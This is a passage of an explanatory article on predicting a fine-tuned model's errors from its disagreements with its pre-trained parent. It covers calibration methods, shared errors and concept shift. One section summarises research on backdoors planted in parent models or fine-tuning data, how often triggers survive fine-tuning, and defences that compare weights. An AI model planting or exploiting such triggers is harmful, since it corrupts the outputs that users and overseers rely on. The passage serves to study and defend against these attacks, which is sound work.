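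In the example, the parent's weighted average is $0.30 \times 2 + 0.69 \times 1.9 - 0.01 \times 5 = 1.861$, and the plain average is −0.37. The best temperature is finite, at about 1.9. The KL divergence is 0.12 with no scaling, 0.09 at the best temperature and 0.44 at infinite temperature.

With two options, the difference between the two averages is $(p_c - \tfrac{1}{2})(z_c - z_o)$, where $c$ is the post-trained model's choice and $o$ is the other option. This is negative whenever the parent gives the choice a probability below one half, so the condition agrees with the proposition in that case. The proof of the general claim shows that the loss grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero and approaches $\ln k$ as the temperature rises. It then assumes its main step, that the loss falls throughout the range between. In the three-option example, the loss falls and then rises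 again.

The practical problem remains despite the mistake, because a shared temperature depends on the average over many questions. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat using only its disagreements in computer security and college chemistry, the temperature kept rising. But a sensible temperature can still be the best fit for individual disagreements, which weakens the case for discarding all of them.

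### Bringing some disagreements back

Discarding every example on which the models disagree can also waste a lot of data. Across the pairs that Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems.

One experiment started from DACA's agreements and gradually added disagreements at full weight. On both datasets, calibration improved until roughly 40% to 60% of the disagreements were included, then got worse. The temperature is plausibly a little too low with agreements alone and too high with all the disagreements included.

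This doesn't show that the parent's outputs contain useful information about the readmitted questions. The method fits only one number, so anything that raised the temperature by the right amount would have helped as much.

SupportCal is meant to set the amount automatically by weighting each disagreement separately. The weight is the parent's relative support (0.30/0.69, or 0.43, in the three-option example) multiplied by the average relative support from a few other pre-trained models of similar size. If that average were 0.5, the disagreement in the example would count for 0.22 of an agreement.

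On MedMCQA, the mean ECE of 12 post-trained models was 31.93% without correction, 6.65% with DACA and 5.07% with SupportCal. SupportCal did better than DACA on all 12, but three models (Gemma3-4B and two Yi models) accounted for about 60% of the average improvement. On MathQA, the mean ECE of seven models was 7.79% with DACA and 5.70% with SupportCal, and Yi-1.5-9B alone accounted for more than half of the improvement. The improvement was smaller on tweet sentiment classification, from 16.59% with DACA to 15.06% with SupportCal.

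Weighting disagreements by the parent's relative support did not always work well without other pre-trained models. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, it gave an ECE of 8.43% on its own, worse than the 6.10% DACA achieved by discarding disagreements. Adding a second pre-trained model lowered the ECE to 6.08%. Luo, Lin and colleagues picked this and four similar cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is, only that a parent's low support for an answer can be a poor guide even to the size of the correction.

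### A jump in the middle of the network

In January 2026, three of DACA's four authors took a different approach in the Dual-Align paper, now listed as *DiCal*. Luo and colleagues looked for the layer where a post-trained model departs from its parent. They applied each network's final readout to its intermediate layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models at each layer.

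On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version were almost identical in the early layers. They stayed close throughout on questions where they gave the same final answer, but their divergence jumped at one intermediate layer when their answers differed.

Some divergence is unavoidable when two models start out nearly identical and end with different answers. The sharpness of the jump is a real finding, though, and it suggests that post-training changed how the model reaches those answers, beyond making it more confident. But Luo and colleagues compare agreements with disagreements, not right answers with wrong ones, so the jump might look the same whether post-training corrected an error or introduced one.

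Dual-Align uses the jump to help fit the temperature. For each question it finds the layer with the largest increase in divergence. It then measures how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread over the layers from there on, and tries to match the parent's value. The larger the jump, the more this counts relative to matching the final probabilities. The January version reports these results on MMLU:

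| Post-trained model | ECE, uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Another table in that version gives Qwen2.5-14B an uncorrected ECE of 23.8%, which matches Gemma's to three decimal places, so it is probably a copying error.

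Finding the exact layer may matter less than the method suggests. In a separate test on Llama, starting from the layer with the largest jump gave an ECE of 2.38%, and always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave 2.85%. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.46 points. Starting a quarter or half of the way through was clearly worse, at 4.7% and 4.9%.

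### Scoring each answer with the parent

Tan and colleagues use the parent more directly. Their method, BaseCal, feeds the post-trained model's answer into the parent and uses the average probability the parent gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence in that answer. It needs no temperature or shared list of options, so it also works for short free-text answers.

On MMLU, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 10.7% without correction, 4.7% with DACA and 3.8% with BaseCal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 25.7%, 7.0% and 3.9%. BaseCal also reduced Llama's ECE on TriviaQA from 17.3% to 3.1%. It did much less well on SQuAD, where the ECE of the three models tested was still between 21% and 32%.

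Running the parent on every answer takes extra time, so Tan and colleagues also trained a faster version. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal layer to the parent's, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset without their correct answers, and then applies the parent's readout to the result. Averaged over five datasets and three models, the ECE was 18.6% with the linear map and 16.4% with the parent itself.

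Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training hides the parent's calibration without destroying it. Much of what the parent would provide is apparently still inside the post-trained model, so running the parent as a second model may add little to error prediction, and skipping it would save computing time.

### Whether better calibration finds more errors

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 70% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help find the errors. Another model with the same accuracy might give its right answers a confidence of 99% and its wrong answers 98%. Its ECE would be about 29%, yet someone checking its least confident answers first would find every error before reaching a correct answer.

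Pre-trained models may have this weakness. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports how well the probability of the correct option separated right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, instruction-tuned models scored between 0.974 and 0.999, and pre-trained models between 0.558 and 0.748. The probability of the correct option can't be used to predict errors, since finding it requires knowing the correct answer. A model that gives the correct option more than half the probability has necessarily chosen it, so very high scores are easy to reach when the probabilities are extreme.

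DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align use disagreement only to choose a temperature. They then apply the same temperature to every answer without checking the parent's answer. With two options, the temperature cannot change which answers have the lowest confidence. With more options, it can reorder some answers by confidence, but not according to whether the parent disagreed. If the conservation group corrected its classifier with DACA, the volunteers would probably label many of the same 300 pictures as before.

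Luo and colleagues report a benefit for abstaining. On MedMCQA, answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate after DACA than before. But before DACA, the overconfident model put far more answers above the threshold, including many that ranked lower in confidence. To show that DACA improved the ranking, they would have to compare accuracy on the same number of top-ranked answers from each version.

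BaseCal provides better evidence because it uses the parent to score each answer individually. When the two models disagree on a multiple-choice question, the parent can give the post-trained model's letter at most 50%, since it rates another letter higher. If those scores are well calibrated, answers scored below 50% are wrong at least about half the time.

Llama's ECE of 3.8% on MMLU limits how often its low-scoring answers can be correct. If a fifth of its answers had scores below 50%, averaging 30%, at most 49% of those answers could be correct, because a gap of more than 19 points in a fifth of the answers would by itself push the overall ECE above 3.8%. So a low score from the parent probably does mark errors on these questions. However, the low scores also include cases where the parent agreed but was unsure, so this isn't evidence about disagreement alone.

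The Brier score supports the same conclusion. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and it improves with both better calibration and better separation. On MMLU, Llama's score was 0.180 with DACA and 0.147 with BaseCal. The two methods had similar ECEs, so better calibration is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

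In the same table, temperature scaling with labels had a lower ECE than DACA but a worse Brier score (0.202), although both methods only rescale the same model's outputs. They may not have started from the same measure of confidence, which is a reason to be cautious about the comparison.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested separation directly and got a very different result. They ran five Qwen3 models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, on two sets of mathematics problems and three of factual questions. Each model's parent scored either the final answer without the reasoning or the whole response. The table shows the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, averaged over the datasets.

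| Post-trained model | Parent, answer only | Parent, whole response | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The parent did no better than guessing when it had to predict the result of a calculation without seeing the working. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the post-trained models were right between 81% and 95% of the time, but the calibration error of the parent's scores was 0.81. An error that large means the parent gave most of the correct answers very little probability.

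When the parent scored whole responses, it tended to give the wrong ones higher scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, reversing the score would have raised the result from 0.34 to 0.66, but knowing to reverse it would have required some labelled answers. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the parent can't judge these responses because they contain long reasoning and come from a much more able model. The score also averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens, only a few of which are the answer, so it may mostly measure how predictable the wording is.

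The last column shows how often the post-trained model gives the same answer when asked the same question 100 more times. This takes far more compute than running the parent once, but it separates right answers from wrong ones without using a parent.

BaseCal's good results are compatible with these poor ones. Tan and colleagues tested multiple-choice and short factual answers, and say they left complex reasoning unexplored. On a multiple-choice question, the parent assigns probabilities to the same few letters, which makes them easy to interpret. But after a thousand words of reasoning in a style the parent never learned, its probabilities reflect many things besides whether the answer is right.

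The simplest evidence would be the post-trained model's accuracy on questions where it agrees with its parent and, separately, on questions where it disagrees. DACA, SupportCal and the January version of Dual-Align don't report these figures, although all three methods already have to sort or compare these questions.

The disagreement rates still allow a rough estimate of how often the post-trained model is wrong when it disagrees with its parent. By the earlier result, it is wrong on between $(D - G)/2$ and $D - G$ of its $D$ disagreements, where $G$ is the gain in correct answers. The median disagreement rate on MedMCQA is 28.9%. If post-training had raised accuracy by 5 points, disagreements on which the post-trained model was wrong would make up 12% to 24% of all questions, or 41% to 83% of disagreements. If the model's overall error rate was below 41%, errors would then be more common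 among disagreements than overall. With a gain of 15 points, the lower limit falls to 24%, and the disagreement rate alone would not show whether this holds for a model that gets a third of the questions wrong.

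## Errors that both models make

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the fine-tuned model begins with every mistake its parent makes. Training corrects some of these mistakes, but both models still make the rest. Volunteers who check only the disagreements will miss these shared errors.

Suppose the conservation group's older cameras photographed most of their foxes beside wire fences, so the parent learned to treat a fence as a sign of a fox. If the fine-tuning pictures contain no fences, they don't correct this association. When a badger later walks along a fence, both models may label it "fox".

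### Misleading cues from pre-training

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a parent model on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but not with cats, then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. The fine-tuned model's answers still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture, even when they retrained every layer. Both models choose between the same two labels, so both would tend to label a cat photographed with its owner as a dog.

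Salman and colleagues also found misleading cues that nobody had planted. One was a chain-link pattern, which networks trained on ImageNet associate with fences. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and laid the pattern over the test images. This shifted the network's predictions towards particular classes, but not those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning on the right pictures can stop a model from relying on a cue. In another test, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dogs in the pre-training data, then scattered the same square over fine-tuning pictures of every class. Retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the final layer left some of it. The group could do something similar by labelling pictures of several species beside fences, but it would first have to know that fences were the problem.

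A fine-tuned model often does not inherit its parent's bias. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one parent to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 pictures to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared how often the resulting models wrongly reported an attribute in women and in men. The gender-trained parent led to a larger gap than any of the others on four attributes, but not on the other seven. For bags under the eyes, the most affected attribute, the difference between parents disappeared with about 4,096 fine-tuning pictures, far more than a group with a few hundred labels would have.

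*From Global to Local* (2025) reports 28 comparisons between measures of social bias in CLIP models and bias in the systems built on them, none of which showed a strong correlation. Knowing that a parent is biased may therefore reveal little about which errors its fine-tuned model will make.

A network can also retain a misleading cue after fine-tuning without the cue having much effect on its answers. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an attention head, a component that determines which parts of an image the network draws on. In a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, one head concentrated on text stamped in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of the 123. But when they disabled this head and two similar ones in an X-ray classifier, the label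 changed on 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. Another possibility is that the corner text had little influence on the labels, in which case it wouldn't have caused shared errors.

Fine-tuned language models can still rely on misleading cues. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on hospital notes wrongly inferred drug use from 32% of notes that mentioned alcohol, compared with 12% of notes that didn't. The paper suggests that pre-training is the source, but the model it tested without fine-tuning was the much larger Llama-70B, so the results don't show how many of these errors the smaller model inherited.

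A fine-tuned model's error can come from its parent even when the parent does not make the same error. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned the language models OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting prior beliefs affect judgements about whether an argument is valid. The scores grouped more clearly by parent than by instruction data, although neither grouping was tight.

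Itzhak and colleagues give the parent models' own scores for three biases, and the parents showed little or none of each. On one measure of belief bias, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Disagreement with the parent could reveal errors like these, because the parent doesn't make them. Comparing two models fine-tuned from the same parent might not reveal them, because both could have the same bias.

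### Inputs designed to fool the parent

An attacker can download an open parent model and look for small changes to an image that make the model answer wrongly. The altered image may then also fool models fine-tuned from that parent, even if the attacker has never had access to them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial images carried over more often between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that models built on the same foundation also tended to make similar mistakes. In one example, most of them detected a person who wasn't there.

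*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) compares seven earlier attack methods on classifiers built from six kinds of pre-trained network. The attacks' success rates ranged from 7% to 52%. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that fool an open vision-language model often no longer fool it after the whole model is fine-tuned, though attackers can partly compensate for this.

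These rates don't show how many errors label disagreement would miss. If both models label an altered picture of a badger "fox", they share the error and nothing flags it. If the parent labels it "fox" and the fine-tuned model labels it "cat", the disagreement flags the picture. If the attack causes an error only in the parent, the models disagree even though the fine-tuned model is right, so a volunteer checks the picture unnecessarily.

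### Triggers planted in the parent

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed that a backdoor planted in a parent can pass to models fine-tuned from it. They tested this on recognising digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. After fine-tuning on clean data, the trigger worked on 96.6% of digit images and on all the images in the other three tasks. Accuracy on ordinary images was within about a percentage point of the accuracy of a model with a clean parent, except for faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. Of the four defences they tried, only retraining more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, and this could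 reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

In these experiments, the parent didn't have the attacker's chosen label, so nobody could find the backdoor by looking for that label in the parent's answers. The group also couldn't compare the two models' labels directly. Training a new final layer on the parent's features would allow that comparison, but the new layer would probably also respond to the trigger, which works by changing those features.

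Fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) points out that many of the known exceptions depend on frozen layers or a small change of setting. Recent results range from partial to complete survival:

- In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model's trigger still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Ordinary accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model with a clean parent.
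- *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning, a backdoor designed to survive worked 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, and an earlier design worked 31.7% of the time.
- *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on one set of tasks for AI agents and 100% on another, even after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.
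- *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a trigger planted in a two-class sentiment classifier still worked every time after fine-tuning on a five-class version of the task.

A corrupted parent doesn't always show the fault. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that stays inactive in the parent and takes effect only after fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 0.1% of the pre-training data was corrupted, and the backdoor emerged once supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the right format. It then persisted through preference training and reinforcement learning. The test was counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so the backdoor may have worked on only a small share of attempts.

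### Triggers planted during fine-tuning

If the attacker corrupts only the fine-tuning data, the parent won't respond to the trigger. Suppose a poacher wants foxes to go unrecorded and plants a trigger that makes the fine-tuned model label pictures "empty". The table shows the labels for a fox picture that contains the trigger.

| What the attacker corrupted | Parent model | Fine-tuned model | Do the labels differ? |
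|---|---|---|---|
| The parent, and the trigger survives fine-tuning | empty | empty | no |
| The parent, but fine-tuning erases the trigger | empty | fox | yes |
| The parent, but the trigger works only after fine-tuning | fox | empty | yes |
| The fine-tuning data | fox | empty | yes |

Disagreement can expose a trigger planted in the fine-tuning data, but not one that was already active in the parent and survived fine-tuning. For detecting triggers, it matters more that the parent comes from a trustworthy source than that it is highly accurate.

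Even with a clean parent, a few triggered pictures could be hard to find. If 10 of the group's 2,000 disagreements were triggered pictures, a random sample of 300 would probably contain one or two. Relative support should help, because a clean parent that recognises the fox will give "empty" very little probability. But the parent can give just as little probability to the fine-tuned model's legitimate corrections. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) likewise warns that methods that compare a fine-tuned model's internals with its parent's may mistake the effects of fine-tuning for a backdoor. The paper proposes also testing such methods on a model that saw the trigger during fine-tuning but learned no backdoor from it.

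Other defences compare the two models' weights, so they can check a model before it receives any triggered input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a score that flagged every backdoored model in its experiments. At first the score also flagged two of the six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting the score for how much each model's weights had changed overall removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, however, a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. For one family of language models, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

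A defence tested in *Malice in Agentland* also uses the change in weights, but to identify individual malicious tasks. It flagged all of them, along with 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

Like comparing labels, subtracting the parent's weights misses a backdoor that fine-tuning left unchanged, because the backdoor cancels out. *Lie Detector* (2025) instead compares two models to find possible triggers, then fine-tunes both briefly on clean data. It treats a model as backdoored if this fine-tuning lowers the trigger's success rate by more than 20%, so it would miss a trigger that survives fine-tuning completely.

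### How often language models make the same mistake

Most shared errors don't involve an attacker, and models can make the same mistakes even when neither was derived from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

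Related models gave the same wrong answer more often. On the second leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate at which wrong answers matched, and coming from the same company added about 7, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also had more errors in common. The pair most like a parent and its fine-tuned model was a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

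The difference between 60% and 97% would matter a great deal to the conservation group. In an earlier example, the fine-tuned model made 100 errors, of which 20 were regressions and 80 were on images the parent also got wrong. If the two models chose the same wrong label for 60% of those 80, they would share 48 errors, and disagreement would flag the other 52. At 97%, they would share 78 and disagreement would flag 22, so an error would be slightly less likely when the models disagreed than when they agreed.

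Post-training may make language models' mistakes more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that this trend is steeper among instruction-tuned models than among pre-trained ones. The paper suggests that developers may be using similar instruction data.

Related models don't always make more similar errors than unrelated ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. On one set of questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. But the errors of models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than those of other models.

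Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question to which all four models tested gave the same answer, one that differed from the official answer. It also found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though it compared only 46 questions.

Trusting agreement can have serious consequences. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open language models whether claims were true. They adjusted the models' thresholds to correct a tendency to answer "yes" too often. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

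### Replacing the parent with an unrelated model

The group could compare its classifier with a model that someone else trained on different pictures. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that helps show how much this could gain. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

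The first term is the overlap expected by chance. In the group's example, the parent was wrong on 30% of pictures, the fine-tuned model on 10%, and both on 8%, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.36. If an unrelated model were as accurate as the parent, but its errors had a correlation of 0.26 with the fine-tuned model's, the two would both be wrong on 6.6% of pictures. But if the unrelated model were wrong on 40% of pictures because it had never been trained for this kind of camera, the same correlation would give 7.8%, and most of the reduction in shared errors would be lost.

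Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' probes averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Yet both probes accepted the same false claim at similar rates, 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). With both types, disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

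These claims were either true or false, so two models that were both wrong always agreed. With many species to choose from, an unrelated model might pick a different wrong label, and the disagreement would expose the error. The group would have to check how often this happens, because models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

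Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink their responses together. They then formed groups of five varied models, and each group answered questions by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for random groups of similar ability, which is a modest gain for a method that requires running five models.

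The second model's accuracy may matter more for predicting errors than its independence from the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports that, on three sets of questions, an answer's low probability under a second language model predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. However, the second model was usually more accurate than the first, which is not true of most pre-trained parents.

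### Looking for errors among the agreements

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. On the three harder datasets, this check showed that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that rarely contradict themselves can still make many such errors.

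Scores that measure how familiar a picture looks, such as ODIN, could also find some shared errors, including the night-time badgers. But they would be less likely to find a daytime badger beside a fence if the rest of the picture looked familiar. Distance scores also have a mixed record. DATIS was a strong baseline for MetaSel but did poorly on Li and colleagues' corrupted inputs.

A detector that looks for unusual activity inside a network may do better on backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that one such detector caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 8,000 pictures contained triggers, it would flag about 800 clean pictures along with the 10 triggered ones.

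Checking a random sample of agreements is simpler. If the group's models were wrong on 6% of the 6,000 pictures they agree on, a random sample of 50 would contain about three errors, enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. But if only 10 of the 6,000 pictures contained a trigger, the same sample would have about an 8% chance of including at least one.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims that two probes had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked 10% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector needed labelled examples of shared errors. On datasets it hadn't been trained on, its score for ranking false claims above true ones fell from 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66 (guessing scores 0.5).

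A detector that used only one model's internal activity did slightly better than the one that used both models'. More accurate probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better still, scoring 0.90. If the same is true of camera-trap pictures, training a better classifier would be the group's best chance of finding shared errors.

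## Correct predictions that disagreement flags

When fine-tuning corrects one of the parent's errors, the two models disagree, so the correct answer is flagged. The more of these errors fine-tuning corrects, the more correct answers the volunteers will find among the flagged pictures. They may accept this if the other flagged pictures include errors that are hard to find in other ways. In some settings, though, corrections are so common that the flagged pictures contain no more errors than a random sample of the same size.

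### Weak parents and missing classes

Suppose the conservation group starts from a parent that can't distinguish its ten species and picks among them at random. The parent will match the fine-tuned model's label on about one picture in ten, whether that label is right or wrong. If the fine-tuned model is 90% accurate, the two models will disagree on about 900 of 1,000 pictures, and the fine-tuned model will be wrong on about 90 of those. That 10% error rate is the same as in the whole set, so disagreement doesn't help predict which labels are wrong.

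A parent that did well in its original setting can still be this weak in the new one. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network behind most language models. They proved that it does no better than random guessing when the new inputs have no directions in common with the training inputs. The rule linking inputs to answers stays the same in their analysis, so covariate shift alone can reduce a parent to guessing.

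Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Phi 1 and its successor Phi 1.5, on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Phi 1 got 59.0% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and Phi 1.5 got 74.7%. Regressions made up 7.8% of the questions, so repairs must have made up 23.4%. Phi 1.5 was therefore wrong on 25.0% of the questions where the models disagreed and 25.5% of those where they agreed. Phi 1 isn't the parent of Phi 1.5, but the arithmetic would be the same if it were.

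A parent can also be accurate on the classes it knows but have no label for others. Yan and colleagues trained a network on 500 of ImageNet's classes, then fine-tuned it on all 1,000. On pictures from the original 500 classes, the error rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% after fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the fine-tuned model had twice as many labels to choose from. Predictions changed from right to wrong on 8.0% of these pictures and from wrong to right on 2.0%, so the fine-tuned model was wrong in at least 80% of the disagreements.

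Pictures from the 500 new classes would give the opposite result. The parent can never label them correctly, so it disagrees with every correct prediction the fine-tuned model makes on them. If the conservation group adds new species, it should compare the models only on pictures that the fine-tuned model assigns an old label. The parent always disagrees with a new label, so the group has to rank the remaining pictures another way, such as by confidence.

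### When the labelling rule changes

Concept shift can make even an accurate parent disagree with the fine-tuned model's correct predictions. Suppose a company's spam filter has always let newsletters through, but the company then decides to treat them as spam. The parent still follows the old rule, while the fine-tuned model has learned the new one. The table shows how the two models might classify 1,000 messages.

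| | Newsletters | Other messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 675 | 675 |
| Repairs | 291 | 4 | 295 |
| Regressions | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared errors | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Error rate where the models disagree | 0% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Error rate where they agree | 100% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The fine-tuned model is right on 97% of the messages under the new rule. The parent is right on 68%, although it would have scored 98% under the old rule. The two models disagree on 301 messages, and the fine-tuned model is right on 295 of them. Checking all 301 would therefore find six errors, fewer than the nine or so expected in a random sample of the same size.

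The signal becomes useful again if the company separates the two kinds of message. Among the other messages, six of the ten disagreements are errors. Among the newsletters, the parent always gives the old answer, so the fine-tuned model is wrong whenever it agrees with the parent. The company should therefore check newsletters on which the models agree and other messages on which they disagree. These 19 messages contain 15 of the 30 errors.

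This requires a way to recognise the messages that the new rule affects. If the company could identify every newsletter perfectly, it could mark them all as spam. Even a rough test, such as looking for an unsubscribe link, could help by showing whether agreement or disagreement is the warning sign for a particular message.

### Style and format in language models

Post-training changes a language model's writing style as well as its knowledge, and a change of wording can look like a disagreement. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had post-trained models answer 1,000 requests. They checked how highly the parent ranked each token, given the answer so far. On average, the parent ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the parent's top three, and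 many of those were stylistic words such as "However" and "Here".

Even so, a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the parent didn't rank first. If the group counted any difference in wording as a disagreement, it would flag almost every long answer. The models also differed most near the start of an answer, so averaging over all tokens would tend to make short answers look more suspicious than long ones.

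Lin and colleagues also found that most of the words stating the facts were the parent's top-ranked choices. This doesn't show that the parent would have answered correctly by itself, because it was given the beginning of the post-trained model's answer. If that beginning contained a mistake, the parent might continue from it.

*Nudging* (2024) reports that parents and post-trained models choose different tokens more often where the parent is less certain, so some of the disagreement over tokens may provide little information beyond the parent's own uncertainty.

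More recent work shows that the differences can affect accuracy as well as style. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter parent with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using competition mathematics problems. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the parent was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for one version and more than 98% for the other. The team then had the parent write solutions, but replaced a small share of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This gradually recovered the accuracy gained in training. Putting a similarly small share of the parent's choices into the trained model's solutions removed the gain.

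Much of the improvement therefore came from these few disagreements. An error predictor that marked each of them as a likely error would flag many of the choices that made the model better at mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning changed far more tokens than reinforcement learning did in the same study. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' method and found the same contrast. It attributes a substantial part of the change after supervised fine-tuning to the content and presentation of the model's answers, not only its reasoning.

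Comparing only the final answers avoids most differences in style, but a program has to find those answers first. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave a number when the question asked for a letter, and others that put their answers inside code. The scoring program could mark such answers as wrong even when they were correct. Models trained further on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when asked questions in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Before using disagreement to predict errors, the group would need to read some of the disagreements to check that the two answers really differ.

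### How often updates cause regressions

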